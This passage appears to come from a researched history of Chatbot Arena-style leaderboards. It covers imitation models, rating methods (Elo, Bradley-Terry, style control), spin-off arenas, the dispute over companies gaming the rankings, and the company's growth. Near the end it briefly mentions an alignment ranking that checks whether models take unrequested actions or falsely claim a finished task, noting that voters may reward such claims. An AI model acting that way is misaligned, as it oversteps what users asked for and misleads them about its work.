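The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT's replies. Many of the replies came from conversations that users had posted online, the same source LMSYS had used for Vicuna. Then 71 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the models' replies to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The majority view of three workers decided each comparison. The team left out coding prompts, as in the Koala test, and also left out non-English ones.

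The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were surprised by how good the models seemed, so they went on to test them on questions with known answers. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After training on general ChatGPT replies | After training on ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
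|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The general training, which had impressed the workers, made the models worse at answering factual questions and did not improve their scores on exam questions or programming problems. Training on factual questions helped only with that kind of question.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Before the training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. With the most training data, it did so in 81%, compared with 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. The share of replies in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same format as ChatGPT, a neat list with a summary at the end, but its explanation was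 completely wrong.

This supports the objection, but less strongly than the 70% figure suggests, because that figure counts every tie as a success. If each tie counts as half a success, the imitation model's score against ChatGPT could have been from 35% to 70%, depending on the number of ties. On the 25 May ratings, Vicuna's expected score against GPT-3.5-turbo was 37%, within that range. The Arena's voters may therefore have judged much as the paid workers did, and they still ranked ChatGPT clearly above its imitator, Vicuna.

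On 25 May, Vicuna was 200 points ahead of LLaMA-13B, the model LMSYS had made it from. In Gudibande's experiment, similar training on the same LLaMA produced a model that got fewer facts right than the original. Voters had reason to prefer Vicuna, since LLaMA often fails to follow a request at all, but the 200-point lead probably didn't mean that Vicuna knew more.

The paid workers did notice some real differences in ability, preferring imitation models built on larger base models, which also did better on the benchmarks. Adding more ChatGPT replies to the training data soon stopped improving the workers' ratings. In its 25 May post, LMSYS had speculated that good training data mattered more than size, because Vicuna-7B finished above every open model except the larger Vicuna. It allowed that larger models might still be better at complex reasoning or trivia, and Gudibande's results give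 good reason to take that possibility seriously.

Replacing the crowd with GPT-4 did not solve the problem, because GPT-4's verdicts followed the same trends as the workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues recommended expert judges and very difficult prompts, much as LMSYS had promised. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper on the Arena that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and that visitors' questions were varied and demanding enough to tell models apart. But both the models and the visitors had changed a good deal since May 2023.

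## What later leaderboards kept and what had to change

Several other groups have copied the Arena's routine with few changes. A visitor writes a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, the visitor votes, and the site reveals the models' names. The votes are combined to rate every model on one public scale. LMSYS soon had to replace the calculation behind that scale, and later had to deal with companies that had a lot to gain from a high rank.

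### Arenas for code, French and speech

BigCode, an open research project on language models that write code, built a site on top of Chatbot Arena because people often misjudge a program when they only read it. The site runs both models' programs and lets visitors try the resulting game or web page before voting (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *BigCodeArena*). It shows both results at the same time so that a fast model doesn't win votes for its speed. The team ranked ten models using 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. Running the programs partly answers the objection that lay voters cannot judge difficult answers, since someone who can't read code can still see that a game doesn't start. It helps less with faults that don't show on the screen, such as a security hole.

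BigCodeArena's rating code also has traces of LMSYS's. It contains an instruction to fix LLaMA-13B at 800 points, which also appears in the copy of LMSYS's code on Hugging Face, although LLaMA-13B was not among BigCode's ten models. But BigCode left a factor of ln 10 out of its main calculation, so a 400-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to one in its ratings, compared with ten to one in LMSYS's.

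The French government opened compar:IA in October 2024 to collect prompts and votes in French, which are scarce in public data. Its first version derived from LMSYS's code, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) in *compar:IA*. After the vote, the site shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. By February 2026 it had collected over 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Unlike the original Chatbot Arena, it lets visitors choose which two models to compare. According to Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) in *What Wins a Vote?*, pairs chosen by visitors supplied 19% of the French votes that had a winner, and random pairs supplied 72%.

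The format also works for more than text. The developer realmrfakename credited LMSYS's site as the inspiration for TTS Arena, where two unnamed models read out a line the visitor has typed. TTS Arena's *Introduction* explains that the usual alternative, a small panel of listeners in a laboratory, is a poor way to judge whether a voice sounds natural. Voters need a Hugging Face account at least 30 days old, which makes it harder to vote many times for a favourite.

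### Why the rating method had to go

An Elo rating depends on the order of the votes. Suppose two equally good models start at 1000, the K-factor is 32, and each model wins one battle. The first winner rises to 1016 and the loser drops to 984. When the other model then wins, it gains 17.5 points instead of 16 because the result counts as a mild upset. The later winner finishes three points ahead, at 1001.5 to 998.5, although the two models have identical records.

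With the K-factor of 4 in LMSYS's later code, the gap would be only 0.05 points. But the extra weight on recent results adds up over thousands of battles, so reshuffling the July 2023 votes could move StableLM by 50 points or more. This weighting makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. LMSYS explained in December 2023 that most of its models never changed and that it had the complete record of votes, so it didn't need a method that processed them one at a time.

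A month earlier, *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had tested how much Elo ratings depend on the order of battles. The team at Cohere, an AI company, simulated 1,000 battles between two models and then shuffled the results into up to 10,000 orders. When one model won at least 60% of the time, the order hardly mattered. When the models were nearly equal, ratings from a single order often put the weaker one ahead, especially with a large K-factor. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings much steadier. With human votes, the order also made little difference when one model won 64% of comparisons, but it mattered a lot when two versions of Dolly split them 51 to 49.

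A small K-factor caused a different problem. In one simulation, model A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never played C. With a K-factor of 1, B finished 20 points above A even after averaging over 100 orders. B gained points by beating C, and A's slight edge over B moved the ratings too slowly to offset this. With a K-factor of 16, A ranked first in the averaged ratings.

When the votes themselves are misleading, averaging cannot help, and the only fix is to collect more votes. A model that wins 51% of battles in the long run will lose more than half of a given 1,000 about a quarter of the time, and any sensible method will then rank it second.

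LMSYS had adopted much the same remedy as Boubdir and colleagues recommended, calculating Elo ratings for 1,000 random orders of the votes. The ratings became stable, but the margins of error were too wide because they still included the variation between orders. In December 2023, LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one fixed strength per model to all the results at once by maximum likelihood, as Anthropic had done. In the example above, the quantity to maximise is

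$$\log p + \log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first model wins. The maximum is at $p=0.5$, so the two models get equal ratings whichever of them won first.

LMSYS estimated the margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the votes and refitting the rating model. New language models with few votes now correctly got wider margins than the others. The average ratings and the ranking hardly changed, so the main benefits were stability and accurate margins. LMSYS also kept the familiar chess-like scale. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the conversion to that scale "purely cosmetic".

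The new method, Bradley-Terry, assumes that a model stays the same, so LMSYS stopped combining the votes for different versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether voters preferred the older version or whether the voters and opponents had changed in the meantime. Bradley-Terry also gives a vote from last year as much weight as one from today, which becomes a problem if people's questions or standards change.

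### Other tests beside the votes

LMSYS stopped relying on votes alone in June 2023, when it added columns for MT-Bench and MMLU to its leaderboard. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. LMSYS reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. This was much better support for using GPT-4 as a judge than the Vicuna team had in March. LMSYS still warned that such judges may favour longer answers, their own answers, or whichever answer comes first.

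The extra columns showed that people could prefer a model that scored lower on a test of knowledge. Koala scored 44.7 on MMLU, below the 47.0 of LLaMA-13B, the model it was fine-tuned from, yet its Elo rating was 166 points higher. Vicuna-13B beat LLaMA-13B on both measures, scoring 52.1 on MMLU and leading by 235 Elo points.

In 2024, the Arena's team tried to separate an answer's content from its presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the method, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

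$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

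Zilinskas and colleagues applied an extended version of this adjustment to about 127,000 French votes, adding measures such as variety of vocabulary. Of 116 models, 36 moved ten or more places in the ranking. Bold type was associated with a higher chance of winning even after they controlled for length and the other features. But people may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, so the adjustment can remove real quality along with decoration. When the team compared both rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

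### Private tests and unequal access

Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by 2025 investors were judging AI companies partly by their Arena scores. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena had given a few large companies an unfair advantage. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the Arena and began asking questions when one of them seemed to get too few battles.

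The team found that companies could test several unnamed models at once and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 such models in the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Testing several models helps a company learn which version voters really prefer, but it also lets the company pick a version that was just lucky with its votes.

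Singh and colleagues measured the second effect by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but they reported conflicting figures, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It also noted that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary chance. That is true, but a company that is allowed to discard the lower score can benefit from chance. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation for identical versions gives a similar figure.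 A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of five or six points, and the highest-rated of 50 copies should land a little over two standard errors too high. This advantage shrinks as new votes come in after the release.

Choosing the version that voters really prefer can produce a larger and more lasting gain. LMArena considers this good, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This selection is less helpful if the version that wins votes is not the one people get. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different model for download. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the public one.

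LMArena denied that its policy was secret or favoured anyone. It had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any provider could use the service if there was capacity. Large companies submitted more models because they made more. Still, an open policy is most useful to providers that know about it and have many versions to test.

The other complaint was about data, because companies that serve their own models see the prompts visitors send them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from either company took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it deliberately showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8%, giving the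 correct figure as 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues reported 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, which together come close to LMArena's figure.

The prompts are useful to a developer partly because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the team trained the same model on three mixtures and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts:

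| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that no human had voted in this experiment, so it could not show what would happen in the Arena. The result therefore can't be converted into Elo points, but it does show that a developer can make a model much better at the Arena's kind of question without making it better at everything.

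LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to call the published score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every test result, including those of models that were never released, but LMArena did not agree to that.

### Comparing ratings across years

Retired models make it harder to compare ratings from different years. According to Singh and colleagues, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the results it earned against old opponents on old questions. In a simulation with four models, the team changed the mix of questions and retired one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four continued.

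The voters may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only votes between models that had not changed, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and models with fixed downloadable weights, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, the questions or the site.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and for changes to the site. It also appeared over time among votes from the same network address, so new visitors could not explain all of it. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher in 2024 than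 in 2023. Voters may have come to expect more, or they may have read more closely and noticed more mistakes, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

People's choice between the two answers was steadier. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January. This is reassuring for the order of the models, but it does not extend back to the first leaderboards. During the first months, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by up to nine points, though Chen and colleagues had few votes from that period. (LMSYS had added the "both are bad" button only on 29 April 2023, five days after it began collecting votes for the first table.)

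Harsher voters can also shrink the gaps between ratings, because LMSYS's code counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose 64% of a pair's votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them. Its score is then 61%, which gives it a lead of about 75 rating points. If more people reject both answers and the decisive share falls to 50%, its score drops to 58% and its lead to about 58 points, even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

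A model's rating can therefore change even when the model does not. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1274 on 10 May 2023 and 1201 in December, by which time the rating method had also changed. A safer way to compare models from different years is to have them battle each other, or to compare both with models that have stayed in the Arena throughout. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the battles for this purpose.

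### From research project to company

Chiang, the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica and Angelopoulos, who had joined after the launch, turned the Arena into a company in 2025. Zheng and Sheng, the first two names on the launch post, are not among its founders. In September 2025, the company began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

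HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million. The company now ranks the models of potential customers, so it is more important that outsiders can check the ranking than it was when LMSYS ranked its own models. Arena has released its current rating software as an open-source package, but recalculating the leaderboard also requires the votes.

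Besides which answers people prefer, the company now measures whether models get facts right and how well they work as agents on tasks such as coding or analysing documents. With the October funding, it introduced an alignment ranking, which IT之家 says looks at whether a model takes actions the user did not ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Votes are a poor way to detect false claims of completion, because a visitor who believes such a claim may well vote for the model that made it.
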